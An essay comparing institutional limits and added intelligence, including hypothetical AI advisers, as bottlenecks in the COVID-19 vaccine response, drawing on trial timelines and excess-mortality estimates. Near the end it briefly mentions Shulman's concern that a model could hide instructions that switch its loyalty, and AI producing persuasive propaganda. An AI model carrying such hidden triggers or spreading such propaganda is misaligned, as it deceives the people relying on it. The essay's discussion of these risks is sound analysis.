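# What the COVID-19 response shows about intelligence and institutions as limits on pandemic defense

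## What happened between the genome and mass vaccination

SARS-CoV-2, the coronavirus that causes COVID-19, emerged in China in late 2019 and spread around the world within months. Chinese authorities shared its genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and two days later the American company Moderna and its US government partners had settled on a vaccine design. The United States authorized that vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence was shared. It had authorized a similar vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech a week earlier. Most people in poor countries waited through 2021 or longer for a dose.

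People who disagree about what limits a society's defense against disease often cite the pandemic, because designing a vaccine took two days and the remaining steps took eleven months. Some conclude that the science was ready and that laws, agencies and politics held it back. Others think that better research and advice, from people or from artificial intelligence, would have changed the outcome more. Still others point to experiments and manufacturing, which take time no matter who runs them.

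### How the vaccine works and what the trials are for

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for one protein of a virus and contains no virus. For COVID-19 the protein is the spike, which sits on the surface of the virus and lets it enter human cells. Manufacturers wrap the mRNA in tiny particles of fat, because, as Reason's *The Last Pandemic* explains, the body's cells break down bare mRNA quickly. Muscle cells near the injection absorb the particles and make copies of the spike for a while, and the immune system responds with antibodies. The spike by itself does not cause disease, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted when it authorized Moderna's product. To aim at a new virus, a manufacturer changes the sequence and keeps most of the rest. Moderna therefore needed no sample of the virus: Boston magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*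 describes its scientists starting early on Monday, 13 January, from a sequence that had gone online over the weekend. (The speed also rested on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses.)

A design is still only a good guess. Reason cites a 2013 analysis of vaccine projects from 1998 to 2009, which put the chance that a project at the preclinical stage would reach the market at 6% and the average development time at 10.7 years. Companies find out which guesses are right through trials in people, which normally run in three phases. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained* describes their purposes:

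- In phase 1, researchers give the vaccine to a small number of healthy people at increasing doses. They look for harm and for early signs of an immune response.
- Phase 2 takes in hundreds of people of varying health and background, and compares doses.
- Phase 3 assigns thousands of people at random to the vaccine or to a control such as a placebo, and the researchers count who falls ill.

Case counts in phase 3 give the vaccine's efficacy, which is the proportion by which it cuts the risk of illness. In the Moderna data that the FDA reviewed, 11 of 14,134 vaccinated volunteers fell ill with COVID-19, against 185 of 14,073 who received a saltwater placebo. Efficacy is one minus the ratio of the two risks: 1 − (11/14,134) ÷ (185/14,073), or 94.1%. In total, 196 of 28,207 people fell ill, about one in 144. A trial of a few hundred people over the same months would probably have recorded two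 or three cases, too few to tell a good vaccine from a useless one.

Emergency use authorization is the FDA's permission to use a product in an emergency before full approval. By law the agency must find that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. For COVID-19 vaccines the FDA also asked for phase 3 data in which at least half of the vaccine recipients had two months of follow-up after their last dose, and safety data on well over 3,000 recipients followed for at least one month. It also wanted evidence that the factories could make a consistent product. After a company files its request, FDA staff review the data, a panel of outside scientists discusses them at a public meeting, and the staff then decide.

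### The dates

Moderna developed its vaccine jointly with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency. The vaccine's timeline is the better documented of the two because Moderna and the NIH announced most steps as they happened.

| Step | Date (2020) | Days since the previous step | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome published | 11 January | – | 0 |
| Vaccine sequence chosen | 13 January | 2 | 2 |
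| First volunteer injected (phase 1) | 16 March | 63 | 65 |
| Phase 3 trial begins | 27 July | 133 | 198 |
| First efficacy result | 16 November | 112 | 310 |
| US emergency authorization | 18 December | 32 | 342 |

Making and testing the vaccine took up most of the 63 days before the first injection. According to a company press release (Moderna, 2020), Moderna finished the first batch for human use on 7 February, after 25 days. Laboratory testing took until 24 February, when Moderna shipped the batch to the NIH, and a volunteer received the first dose three weeks later.

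The longest step, 133 days, covers phase 1, the start of phase 2 in May and the preparations for phase 3. The phases overlapped a great deal because Moderna and the NIH started the next phase once early data looked good. The original plan for phase 1 was to enroll 45 adults at three dose levels and follow each for a year after the second injection, so under that plan it would still have been running when the FDA authorized the vaccine.

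The first COVID-19 vaccine efficacy trial under Operation Warp Speed, the US government's program to speed up vaccines and buy them in advance, was to recruit about 30,000 adults at about 89 sites and give each of them two injections about 28 days apart (NIH, *Phase 3 clinical trial of investigational vaccine for COVID-19 begins*, 2020). Someone who enrolled on the first day would have had the second injection around 24 August. The investigators then had to wait for infections, though they favored sites near places where the virus was spreading fast. On 16 November NIH (2020) reported an interim analysis of 95 cases, 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group, for an efficacy of 94.5%. All 11 severe cases were in the placebo group. A later analysis with about twice as many cases gave nearly the same estimate.

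The period from the first injection to authorization lasted 277 days, or 81% of the total. That share doesn't show whether anyone could have shortened the period, because its length depended on unavoidable biology (two doses, a month apart), regulators' choices, and chance, which affected how many volunteers were exposed to the virus.

Pfizer and BioNTech moved at nearly the same pace as Moderna. BioNTech began its program by mid-January and partnered with Pfizer in mid-March. The two companies announced their first efficacy result on 9 November, a week before Moderna. CIDRAP's *Early data show Moderna's COVID vaccine 94.5% effective* reports that result as 90%, from a trial with more than 44,000 volunteers. Fuller data put efficacy at 95%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The FDA didn’t ‘approve’ Pfizer’s COVID-19 vaccine. Here’s why* (2020). The FDA authorized the vaccine for people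 aged 16 and over on 11 December, 335 days after the genome was released.

Accounts often give a different number, 326 days. The statistician Witold Więcek uses it in the magazine Asterisk for the time Pfizer and BioNTech took to create, test and authorize their vaccine. Counting 326 days from 11 January gives 2 December, when the United Kingdom's regulator authorized the vaccine, nine days before the FDA did, so the figure appears to end with the British decision. Więcek also writes of 270 further days between Moderna's first injection and FDA authorization, but that count ends on 11 December, the date the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine. Moderna's authorization came a week later. These differences don't change the broad picture, but they matter when someone claims that a reform would have saved two or three weeks, because the choice of vaccine and country can shift the baseline by more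 than two weeks.

All of these numbers would have been very surprising in early 2020. Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH's infectious disease institute, told a televised cabinet meeting in March 2020 that a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half at the earliest. Paul Offit, co-inventor of the rotavirus vaccine, called that "ridiculously optimistic". The fastest vaccine developed until then, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken four years.

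### Doses and deaths to the end of 2021

Once vaccines were authorized, the pace of vaccination depended on supply. Reason lists what the main Western manufacturers planned to produce in 2021: 3 billion doses from AstraZeneca, 2 billion from Pfizer and BioNTech, and 1 billion each from Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed one dose and the others two, so the planned output would have covered about 4.5 billion of the world's nearly 8 billion people. Russian, Chinese and Indian producers added to that supply. But manufacturers fell behind their plans, and rich countries had contracted to buy much of the early output. By the end of 2021, most people in high-income countries had completed a first course, while the great majority of people in low-income countries had not received a dose.

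Excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier trends would predict, is the usual measure of the pandemic's death toll. It includes deaths that nobody recorded as COVID-19 and deaths from indirect causes such as overwhelmed hospitals. Official counts of COVID-19 deaths are a poor way to compare countries because access to testing and how doctors fill in death certificates vary so much (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022, *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*). Where complete death records are missing, estimates of excess mortality come from a statistical model.

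The World Health Organization's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) put the toll for 2020 and 2021 at 14.9 million, with a range from 13.3 to 16.6 million. That was 9.5 million more than countries had reported, according to UN News' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19*. WHO has since revised its estimates. Its *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) gives 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, including 10.4 million in 2021. The summary gives no separate total for 2020, but it puts deaths that year 6.2% above the expected level, compared with 17.9% in 2021. If the expected number of deaths was about the same in both years, there were roughly 3.6 million excess deaths in 2020 and about 14 million over the two years.

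*Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, from the Global Burden of Disease project, gives a separate estimate of 5.89 million excess deaths in 2020 and 9.97 million in 2021, close to 16 million in all. The two sources differ a good deal for 2020 and much less for 2021. In both, 2021 accounts for most of the two-year total, between 63% and 74%, so most of the deaths came after effective vaccines had been authorized. Faster delivery would not necessarily have prevented most of them, since more lethal variants such as Delta arrived in 2021 and some of the excess came from disrupted health care. Still, either a faster trial in 2020 or faster supply in 2021 could have saved a very large number of lives.

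Death tolls also varied enormously between places before vaccines could explain the difference. Global Burden of Disease figures show that 20 countries had fewer deaths than expected in 2020, when almost nobody had a vaccine. Seven countries and territories, including Japan, New Zealand, Taiwan and Mongolia, stayed below the expected level for 2020 and 2021 combined. Peru had 413 more deaths per 100,000 people than expected in 2020. Some of this variation is due to geography and the age of populations, and some to what governments did, so comparing only vaccine development would leave out a large part of the problem.

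### Intelligence, institutions and the question

Intelligence here means the capacity to find, judge and plan solutions, whoever or whatever supplies it. Institutions are the laws, agencies, incentives, contracts and political habits that determine who may act, how fast, and who pays. The two sometimes overlap, as in the FDA's request for two months of follow-up. Choosing two months over one was a judgment about risk that a better-informed adviser might have made differently. But only the FDA had the authority to set the rule, and it also had to consider public trust in the result.

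Intelligence can grow in at least three ways, which people often confuse. A government can fund more human researchers, such as virologists, trial statisticians and epidemic modelers. It can use narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, such as predicting a protein's structure or choosing which travelers to test at a border. Or it might one day have general AI, which nobody had in 2020 and which could do most kinds of intellectual work, including research and planning. A narrow tool speeds up only the step it was built for, while a general system could in principle help with any step, from designing trials to advising a prime minister. So we can't conclude much about general AI from showing that faster protein prediction would have saved few lives in 2020.

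The question is then which of two changes, made alone, would have saved more lives. The first keeps the laws, agencies and contracts of January 2020 but makes far more intelligence available to everyone working within them. The second changes the institutions but keeps the same scientists and tools.

The benefit of speeding up a step should be measured in lives saved, because counting the days saved can mislead. If Moderna had chosen its sequence in two minutes and every later step had taken just as long, authorization would have come two days sooner. If the FDA had authorized the vaccine in September with no doses in the warehouse, hardly anyone would have benefited until the factories caught up. Economists call a step the binding constraint when improving it would have improved the outcome and improving the others would not. The binding constraint may have changed over the two years, from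 testing the vaccine in the autumn of 2020 to making and shipping it in the spring of 2021.

There is no common unit for "more intelligence" and "better institutions", so it is easy to skew the comparison by assuming a modest improvement in one and an unlimited improvement in the other. The comparison is also fair only if both improvements start on the same date. A change that begins in January 2020 can affect only the response to the pandemic, while one that begins ten years earlier could have produced a tested coronavirus vaccine or a standing network of trial sites.

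## The case that institutions set the limit

Some people argue that the hardest intellectual work of the pandemic was over by the middle of January 2020. They attribute most of the later failures to problems with permission, money, coordination and trust, and conclude that a cleverer designer would have changed little. They usually expect that adding artificial intelligence would do little in the next pandemic either.

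The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *My vaccine crackpottery*, a blog post from New Year 2021, that scientists had invented several effective vaccines within days or weeks, and that society then "simply sat on those vaccines for a year". He thought a well-run civilization would have tested and approved the first ones by March or April 2020.

That date is too early. A volunteer injected on 7 February, the day Moderna finished its first batch, would have had the second dose on 6 March. The immune response would have taken another two weeks, and it would have taken a few more to expose volunteers to the virus and see who fell ill. The trial would have ended in mid-April at the earliest, even with no time spent testing the batch or finding the right dose. But Aaronson's broader claim doesn't depend on the April date, because approval in July would still have come five months sooner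 than it did.

*Incapacitated*, Brink Lindsey's 2022 essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes failures in the American response that a better vaccine design in January 2020 would not have fixed. Pfizer applied for authorization on 20 November 2020, but the FDA's outside advisers did not meet until 10 December. Lindsey notes that nearly 40,000 Americans died in between. Most of them must have caught the virus too early for a faster decision to help, so it would mainly have saved people infected later. The government paid generously for vaccines through Operation Warp Speed but set up nothing similar for tests or high-quality masks. Nearly 3,000 state and local health agencies exchanged data patchily with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. By August 2022, 68% of Americans had completed a course of vaccination, compared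 with 76% of Germans and 84% of Australians.

Lindsey goes further and claims that better testing, tracing and isolation could have prevented the overwhelming majority of the nearly 350,000 confirmed American deaths in 2020. He points to Australia and South Korea, with just over 900 deaths each that year, and Taiwan, with seven. But his figures up to August 2022 show 310 deaths per 100,000 people in the United States, 305 in the United Kingdom and 296 in Italy. These three countries have quite different health agencies but nearly the same death rate, so the habits of the CDC and the FDA can't explain much of the toll by themselves. Lindsey could answer that Britain and Italy lacked capacity too, but to avoid a circular explanation he would need to measure capacity by something other than the death toll.

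### Why a better drug does not mean a faster trial

Ruxandra Teslo makes the most careful version of the argument in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). Teslo co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which works to make trials faster and more numerous. She was replying to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had suggested in an interview that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs.

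Teslo thinks Amodei conflated a clinical trial's success rate with its speed. The success rate is the probability that the drug proves safe and effective, and only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed. Speed is how long the trial takes to produce an answer, which depends on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators, shipping vials and waiting for the body to respond. AI that designs better drugs raises the success rate, but recruiting a thousand patients at ten sites takes about as long for a good drug as for a bad one.

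Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Rats are an unusually good animal model for it because they lose bone in much the same way after surgeons remove their ovaries, and drugs that work in the rats tend to work in women. Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development, which suggests that low success rates aren't what holds companies back. Teslo blames the cost of proving a benefit. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Cheap generic drugs for the disease probably put investors off too, and the example can't separate the two causes.

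She also cites a 2015 study of cancer research. The FDA bases about 92% of blood cancer approvals on early markers, such as a change in the blood, so trials are shorter. For solid tumors, it accepts such markers in only about half of approvals. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumors.

Teslo doesn't discuss COVID-19, but IEEE Spectrum's *What AI Can–and Can’t–Do in the Race for a Coronavirus Vaccine* similarly argued during the vaccine race that computation could improve the odds that a candidate works but could not speed up the animal and human trials. The osteoporosis example only partly applies to COVID-19. The disease was so common that Moderna's trial produced its first results in under four months, and governments promised to buy the doses, so investors had much less reason to fear a long and expensive trial.

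The distinction between a vaccine's quality and the speed of its trials also applies to COVID-19. The Moderna vaccine was about as good as anyone could have hoped for, and it still needed nine months of trials and review, though that is already less than Amodei's year. Overlapping phases, government money and a very common infection were the main reasons these trials were so much faster than usual. This supports Teslo's view that a trial's speed depends on how people run it and how common the disease is.

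The two quantities aren't completely independent, though, because a trial needs fewer cases to show that a better vaccine works. If the trial has two equal groups and the vaccine is useless, each case is equally likely to occur in either group. If the efficacy is E, the chance that a given case occurs in the vaccine group is (1 − E)/(2 − E), which is one in three at 50% efficacy and one in eleven at 90%. To have a nine-in-ten chance of telling the vaccine from a useless one, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 90 cases at 50% efficacy and about 12 at 90%. Teslo grants in a footnote that companies can stop a trial early when the effect is overwhelming, but she doesn't see this as a general solution. Stopping early would have helped less in 2020 than this calculation suggests, because the FDA wanted two months of safety follow-up no matter how few cases were needed to show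 efficacy.

### From invention to general use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in general. They distinguish invention, the development of new AI methods, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, norms and ways of organizing work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not by itself speed up the rest. Factory owners, for example, saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because they had to redesign their factories around it.

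Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply these stages to COVID-19. Their essay's only remark about pandemics is that governments have long been accused of spending far too little on preventing them. Narayanan repeated the worry in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, saying that "we're in a terrible position" on pandemics even without AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological progress into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, and argues from history that diffusion takes decades. In the COVID-19 response, decades of work on mRNA count as invention, the vaccines of 2020 as innovation, and the vaccination campaigns of 2021 as adoption and diffusion. But vaccines, many of a kind that nobody had used at scale before, reached most people in high-income countries within about a year of authorization. So governments can raise some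 of the speed limits on diffusion when they are determined to. This supports the case for institutional reform, but it's a problem for anyone who treats slow diffusion as a fixed fact about technology.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), Stanford political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that insufficient intelligence is not the binding constraint on economic growth. He describes an engineer from a leading AI firm who suggested that general AI could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. He answers that people already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, unionized workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want the streets torn up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might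 understand all these obstacles, he writes, but "it will have no way of overcoming them".

Fukuyama doesn't mention COVID-19 either. One important difference from his example is that hardly anyone gained from the spread of the virus, while the people who block a water system mostly gain from the current arrangement. People did have conflicting interests over closing businesses and over who should get the first doses. But much of the fighting was about facts, such as how the virus spread and whether the vaccines were safe, and better knowledge can help settle such questions. Fukuyama's claim also seems too strong for his own example. Many cities have built good water systems despite such opposition, so political skill must make some difference, and part of that skill is judgment and planning.

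### Deregulators and state-builders

People who blame institutions disagree about the remedy. One group thinks regulators blocked too much. Lindsey cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who calls the people who die waiting for a drug the FDA's "invisible graveyard". Officials have a strong reason to be too cautious, because the public is furious when they approve a drug that harms identifiable people, but nobody can tell who would have lived if they had approved a good drug sooner.

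Aaronson mostly belongs in this group. He wanted human challenge trials, which deliberately expose vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers to the virus, and noted that tens of thousands of people had offered to take part. He also asked whether it would have been so bad to let Pfizer and Moderna sell their vaccines to willing buyers during phase 3 trials. He answered the objection that a vaccine for healthy people must be especially safe by saying that the roughly 10,000 people dying each day should count as much as anyone a faulty vaccine might harm. Others objected that haste would frighten the public, when polls already showed that 16% to 40% of Americans planned to refuse a vaccine. Aaronson hoped, without evidence, that satisfied early buyers would reassure everyone else. He wrote that there was "an excellent chance" he was wrong about the whole matter.

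Lindsey belongs to the other group, which thinks the state could do too little. He says the CDC had become a "peacetime agency" that was good at academic research but bad at running an emergency. He would refocus it on infectious disease, fix its data exchange with local agencies and extend the Warp Speed model to tests and masks. He would also suspend drug patents in a pandemic so that manufacturers in poorer countries could make vaccines.

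The two groups overlap considerably. Aaronson wanted governments to spend trillions of dollars on manufacturing, and Tabarrok admired Warp Speed for combining federal money with the speed of private companies. Lindsey would require the FDA to approve, during an emergency, any product that regulators in other advanced countries had already approved. This rule would have sped up approval of Pfizer's vaccine by nine days, the gap between the British and American decisions.

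Their real disagreement is over whether anyone was ready to act once the rules were out of the way. Mateus Araújo, a reader who commented on Aaronson's post, brought up Russia, which approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after only phase 1 and 2 trials. The early approval gained almost nothing because Russia had trouble producing doses, and the public rollout began in December, the same month as in Britain and the United States. American testing fits the deregulators' view better. Big private laboratories could have made tests at scale, but the CDC preferred to work alone and the FDA claimed authority over tests that laboratories had developed themselves.

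### Whether more intelligence would have changed little

Even if all of this is right, more intelligence might still have made a substantial difference. Smarter people or machines might have shortened even the slow steps that consist mostly of forms, meetings and waiting. The length of a vaccine trial depends on choices about sites, the number of participants and what to measure, and investigators who can predict where infections will rise will record the cases they need sooner. In Asterisk, Więcek calls testing the new bottleneck and proposes innovation in trial design, which is intellectual work. Teslo herself accepts that AI can already help "at the margins" by drafting submissions, choosing sites and matching patients to trials.

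The state-capacity diagnosis leaves even more room for intelligence to help, because much of the capacity that Lindsey finds missing is good judgment. He calls the central problem "a failure of imagination". One of his main examples is the CDC's slowness to accept that the virus spreads through the air. Its guidance did not properly acknowledge this until May 2021, although outbreaks on a cruise ship and at a choir practice had suggested it early on. A state can lack analysts and planners as well as masks, and AI could perhaps do some of the analysis and planning.

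Teslo would probably reply that institutions decide whether anyone can use a good idea. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density qualified as a substitute for counting fractures in osteoporosis trials. In her account, the obstacles were institutional rather than scientific. The data was scattered among companies, nobody wanted to pay for something that every competitor could then use for free, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. Something similar happened with challenge trials in 2020, even though Aaronson had publicly proposed them in March and volunteers were willing to take part.

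She also argues that AI can't become reliable enough to make trials a formality without data on humans, which only trials can supply. Her example in *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026) is CAR-T, a treatment that reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. The first versions killed tumor cells in the laboratory but faded quickly in patients. Small trials, often with fewer than ten people, helped researchers work out that the cells needed a second activation signal, and the strength of the result surprised even the designers. Her argument is strongest for cancer and chronic disease, where biology is poorly understood or outcomes take years to appear. It is weaker for a vaccine against a fast-spreading virus, because a trial can produce results in months, and in the case of COVID-19 scientists had already studied related coronaviruses.

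Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the barriers lie outside the AI system, so a more capable system doesn't remove them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

The best evidence for the institutional view may be that American agencies repeated their mistakes after COVID-19. When monkeypox reached the United States in May 2022, Lindsey writes, the CDC again sent all tests through its own network of public laboratories. It brought in commercial laboratories only in late June, and laboratories had completed only about 2,000 tests by the end of that month. Over a million doses of vaccine sat abroad because the FDA had not yet inspected the plant that filled the vials. The same testing problem had occurred with Zika in 2015 and 2016, and the CDC changed nothing despite loud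 criticism. These are failures of one country's agencies, and other countries did better. Lindsey credits bad experiences with two earlier coronavirus outbreaks, SARS in Taiwan and MERS in South Korea, with ending complacency there. American officials could read about both outbreaks, so a lack of information does not explain why they were less prepared.

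## The case that more intelligence would have changed the outcome

People who think more intelligence would have made a large difference can agree that agencies, rules and politics caused much of the delay. But an agency consists largely of people who read reports, predict what will happen and decide what to do. A capable enough AI system could do much of that work or help people do it better. American officials may have had all the facts about SARS and MERS but lacked a forecast they trusted enough to act on.

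Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks trustworthy AI advisers would have changed decisions at every stage of the pandemic, from preparation to vaccination. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects general AI to speed up biology enormously and, given time, to find ways around the laws and habits that slow it down.

### Shulman's AI advisers

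Shulman described his scenario to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview titled *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). Shulman assumes AI systems that forecast events better than people do and whose honesty people can check.

The scenario begins years before the outbreak. Experts had often named coronaviruses as a likely source of the next pandemic. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion and thinks it is worth spending $100 billion this year to block a pandemic next year. He gives no probability, but a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion. The figure therefore makes sense if the risk is about 1% a year and the money removes it completely. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to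 justify much more spending on prevention. If so, governments didn't need AI to do the calculation, and an AI adviser would have changed the outcome only by getting leaders to act on it.

Some of the money would have gone to surveillance networks and sensors, so that hospitals in Wuhan could have identified the new virus when the first patients arrived. Shulman thinks local officials may have tried to keep bad news from their superiors because a panic could have hurt their careers. With AI, national leaders could have pieced together the local situation from newspapers and conflicting reports. They would also have had a forecast of what an uncontrolled outbreak would do to the economy and the party's reputation. Local officials could have followed the AI's advice about what was best for the country, and cited it if anyone blamed them for raising the alarm.

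Early warning would have let governments stop outgoing flights and trace contacts while they could perhaps still contain the virus, as they did SARS. An adviser could have judged whether a tracing system was good enough and explained what to change. In the United States, the CDC's test was faulty and late, and the agency kept others from testing in the meantime. Shulman imagines an adviser showing the president how the spread of the virus would hurt his chances of re-election and recommending that he overrule the CDC.

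Shulman considers Operation Warp Speed large by historical standards but far too small. He thinks it would have been worth spending at least ten times as much to get vaccines moderately faster and end lockdowns slightly earlier. European governments haggled over prices and received fewer early doses, which he says cost them $10 or $100 for every dollar saved. He offers no calculation for either claim, and the value of the extra money depends on how many more doses factories could have made with it. He says politicians are cautious because they look foolish if they buy a vaccine that fails, but usually escape notice if they buy too little of a good one. If everyone could consult an honest AI system and knew that it recommended the purchase, refusing would become the politically riskier choice.

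President Trump wanted a vaccine before the November 2020 election. Shulman thinks an adviser would have warned Trump that the schedule was too slow and recommended human challenge trials. It would also have predicted what would delay the trials, such as quibbles over producing a suitable version of the virus, or committees that waited until after a weekend to make decisions they could have made three days earlier. It could then have named the officials to replace and the regulations to cancel.

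He says briefly that advice on school closures would have brought similar benefits for the learning that pupils lost. He also says that conservatives who distrusted the vaccines might have listened to Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company, if it had told them that refusal was killing conservatives disproportionately and losing their side votes.

### How advice could change decisions

The AI advisers Shulman describes would help partly by changing what leaders expect. A president who believes in February that an outbreak will cost him the election has a strong reason to fix testing at once. Public advice protects leaders who make a controversial choice, because they can cite it if the choice turns out badly. Shulman argues that AI would also give every leader enough experts to carry out decisions. He says that even if Trump badly wanted a faster vaccine, Trump didn't understand all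 the technology and couldn't hire enough trusted experts to see the policy through.

Trump's case doesn't settle whether a lack of expertise was the problem. He had about as strong a reason to want a vaccine quickly as a politician can have, yet the first efficacy result came six days after the election. Someone who blames institutions could argue that an expert in every office would still have lacked the authority to change the FDA's rules. Overruling the agency just before an election might also have made more people distrust the vaccine. An adviser could perhaps have foreseen that reaction and planned for it, but it would still have been a real drawback.

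The advisers in Shulman's scenario appeal to a president's wish for re-election or a ruling party's wish to stay in power, so the scenario doesn't require benevolent leaders. It works when those interests favor a good response. They probably did once the virus was spreading, but they favor prevention much less. If the chance of a pandemic is 1% a year, a president has about a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term without one. An honest adviser, asked only how to win the next election, might recommend spending the $100 billion on something voters would notice. The spending before the outbreak therefore depends on leaders or voters who care about what happens after the next election.

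### Wiblin's objections

One objection Wiblin raised on behalf of skeptics was that some things may be impossible to know without experiments, no matter how intelligent the adviser is. Shulman replied that some people already forecast better than others, so forecasting is a skill. He said people also understand disease and the economy far better than they did 200 years ago, and AI would multiply the effort that goes into such understanding. He added that people who understood the situation deeply in 2020 were more likely to expect a fast vaccine, while others relied too much on how long past trials had taken.

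This reply doesn't depend on what leaders want, but it has limits. Even an expert like Offit thought Fauci's forecast was too optimistic, when it was too cautious. A good forecast also can't fully replace a trial. If a forecaster in March 2020 had given Moderna's vaccine a 70% chance of working, that would have justified building factories, but hardly injecting hundreds of millions of healthy people.

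Training such a forecaster is also difficult. Shulman suggests taking a model whose training data stop at a certain year, asking it about later years and rewarding accurate answers. This works well for questions about individuals, because a million workers provide a million largely independent training examples. World events are harder because there is only one history, and its events are related. Once a model has been trained on whether a recession occurred in 2008, it has also learned something about unemployment in that period, so its later answers about unemployment are no longer real forecasts. Pandemics as large as COVID-19 are so rare that a model could learn little from them directly, and leaders in January 2020 would have had to trust it based on its record on other subjects.

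Wiblin also doubted that people would trust the advice, since many distrust good sources today. Shulman answered that the people who most need to listen are already in power. They can use systems that their own allies have built or checked, and they can change their behavior without convincing everyone else. This reply depends on leaders wanting good outcomes, or at least the popularity that good outcomes bring, more than they want to hear that all is well.

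It also doesn't help with vaccine refusal, where millions of people have to be persuaded. Shulman hopes that rival political groups will address this by training their own AI systems to predict events accurately. They could then use interpretability, methods for examining what happens inside an AI model, to find out what each system treats as true. If the left's and right's systems gave the same answers, people would have a reason to believe them, as they do when scientists of different religions agree about when dinosaurs lived. He admits that a bystander without technical skill might still be unable to tell an honest system from a fake. In 2024 he also thought it would be very hard to be sure that a model from another company or country had no hidden instructions that could switch its loyalty.

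AI might even have increased vaccine refusal. Shulman says abundant AI labor could produce thorough, appealing propaganda for views that few experts will defend, and that some people would ask their AI systems to protect their beliefs from contrary evidence. He expects public understanding to become either much better or much worse than it is today, and his best guess is much better.

Wiblin still objected that politics is about power. Democrats were skeptical of a rushed vaccine while Trump was in office, so they might have asked their own advisers how to delay it. Shulman replied that most activists and voters would find that horrible, and that such sabotage helps a party only when the public blames the wrong side. He thinks the political effect could be enormous if 5% of voters asked an honest system who was responsible and switched their votes accordingly. This argument requires enough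 voters, though not the opposition, to want a good outcome. Those voters must also trust the system, so the argument works only if Shulman is right about trust.

Wiblin pointed out that people could already be more accurate if they wanted to be. Shulman responded by comparing honest AI to science, which overcame strong resistance because its results were visibly useful. That took generations, and a government in a pandemic may have only weeks, so the comparison supports his case only if people trust AI advisers before the outbreak. To build that trust, he wants rival factions to help create and audit the systems, and independent watchdogs to test them for honesty. These are new institutions, so his scenario changes institutions as well as increasing intelligence.

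### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He is applying the economic concept of marginal return, which is the benefit of adding a little more of something while everything else stays fixed. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If each mission takes one of each, an air force with 100 planes and 60 pilots can fly another mission by adding a pilot, but once it has 100 pilots, another adds nothing.

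He rejects the idea that a superhuman system would transform the world in days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He guesses that five things limit what intelligence can do (the COVID-19 examples below are not his):

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells, animals and people take time to respond, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Volunteers in Moderna's phase 3 trial had to wait about 28 days between injections, however clever the investigators were.
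- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. In January 2020, nobody had data on how people would respond to the new vaccine.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. The timing of a new variant such as Delta may be partly like this.
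- Human constraints include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behavior of governments. Europe's haggling over vaccine prices is an example.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light. They hardly mattered in the pandemic.

Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology because a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of its progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that general AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast and compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years.

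mRNA vaccines are on his list of discoveries, so a few more years of such intelligence before 2020 might have produced better vaccines or cheaper ways to make them. But he also says that other scientists' lack of support often delays promising work for many years, and cites the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. In such cases someone has already had the idea, and more intelligence helps only if it also persuades the people who decide what to fund.

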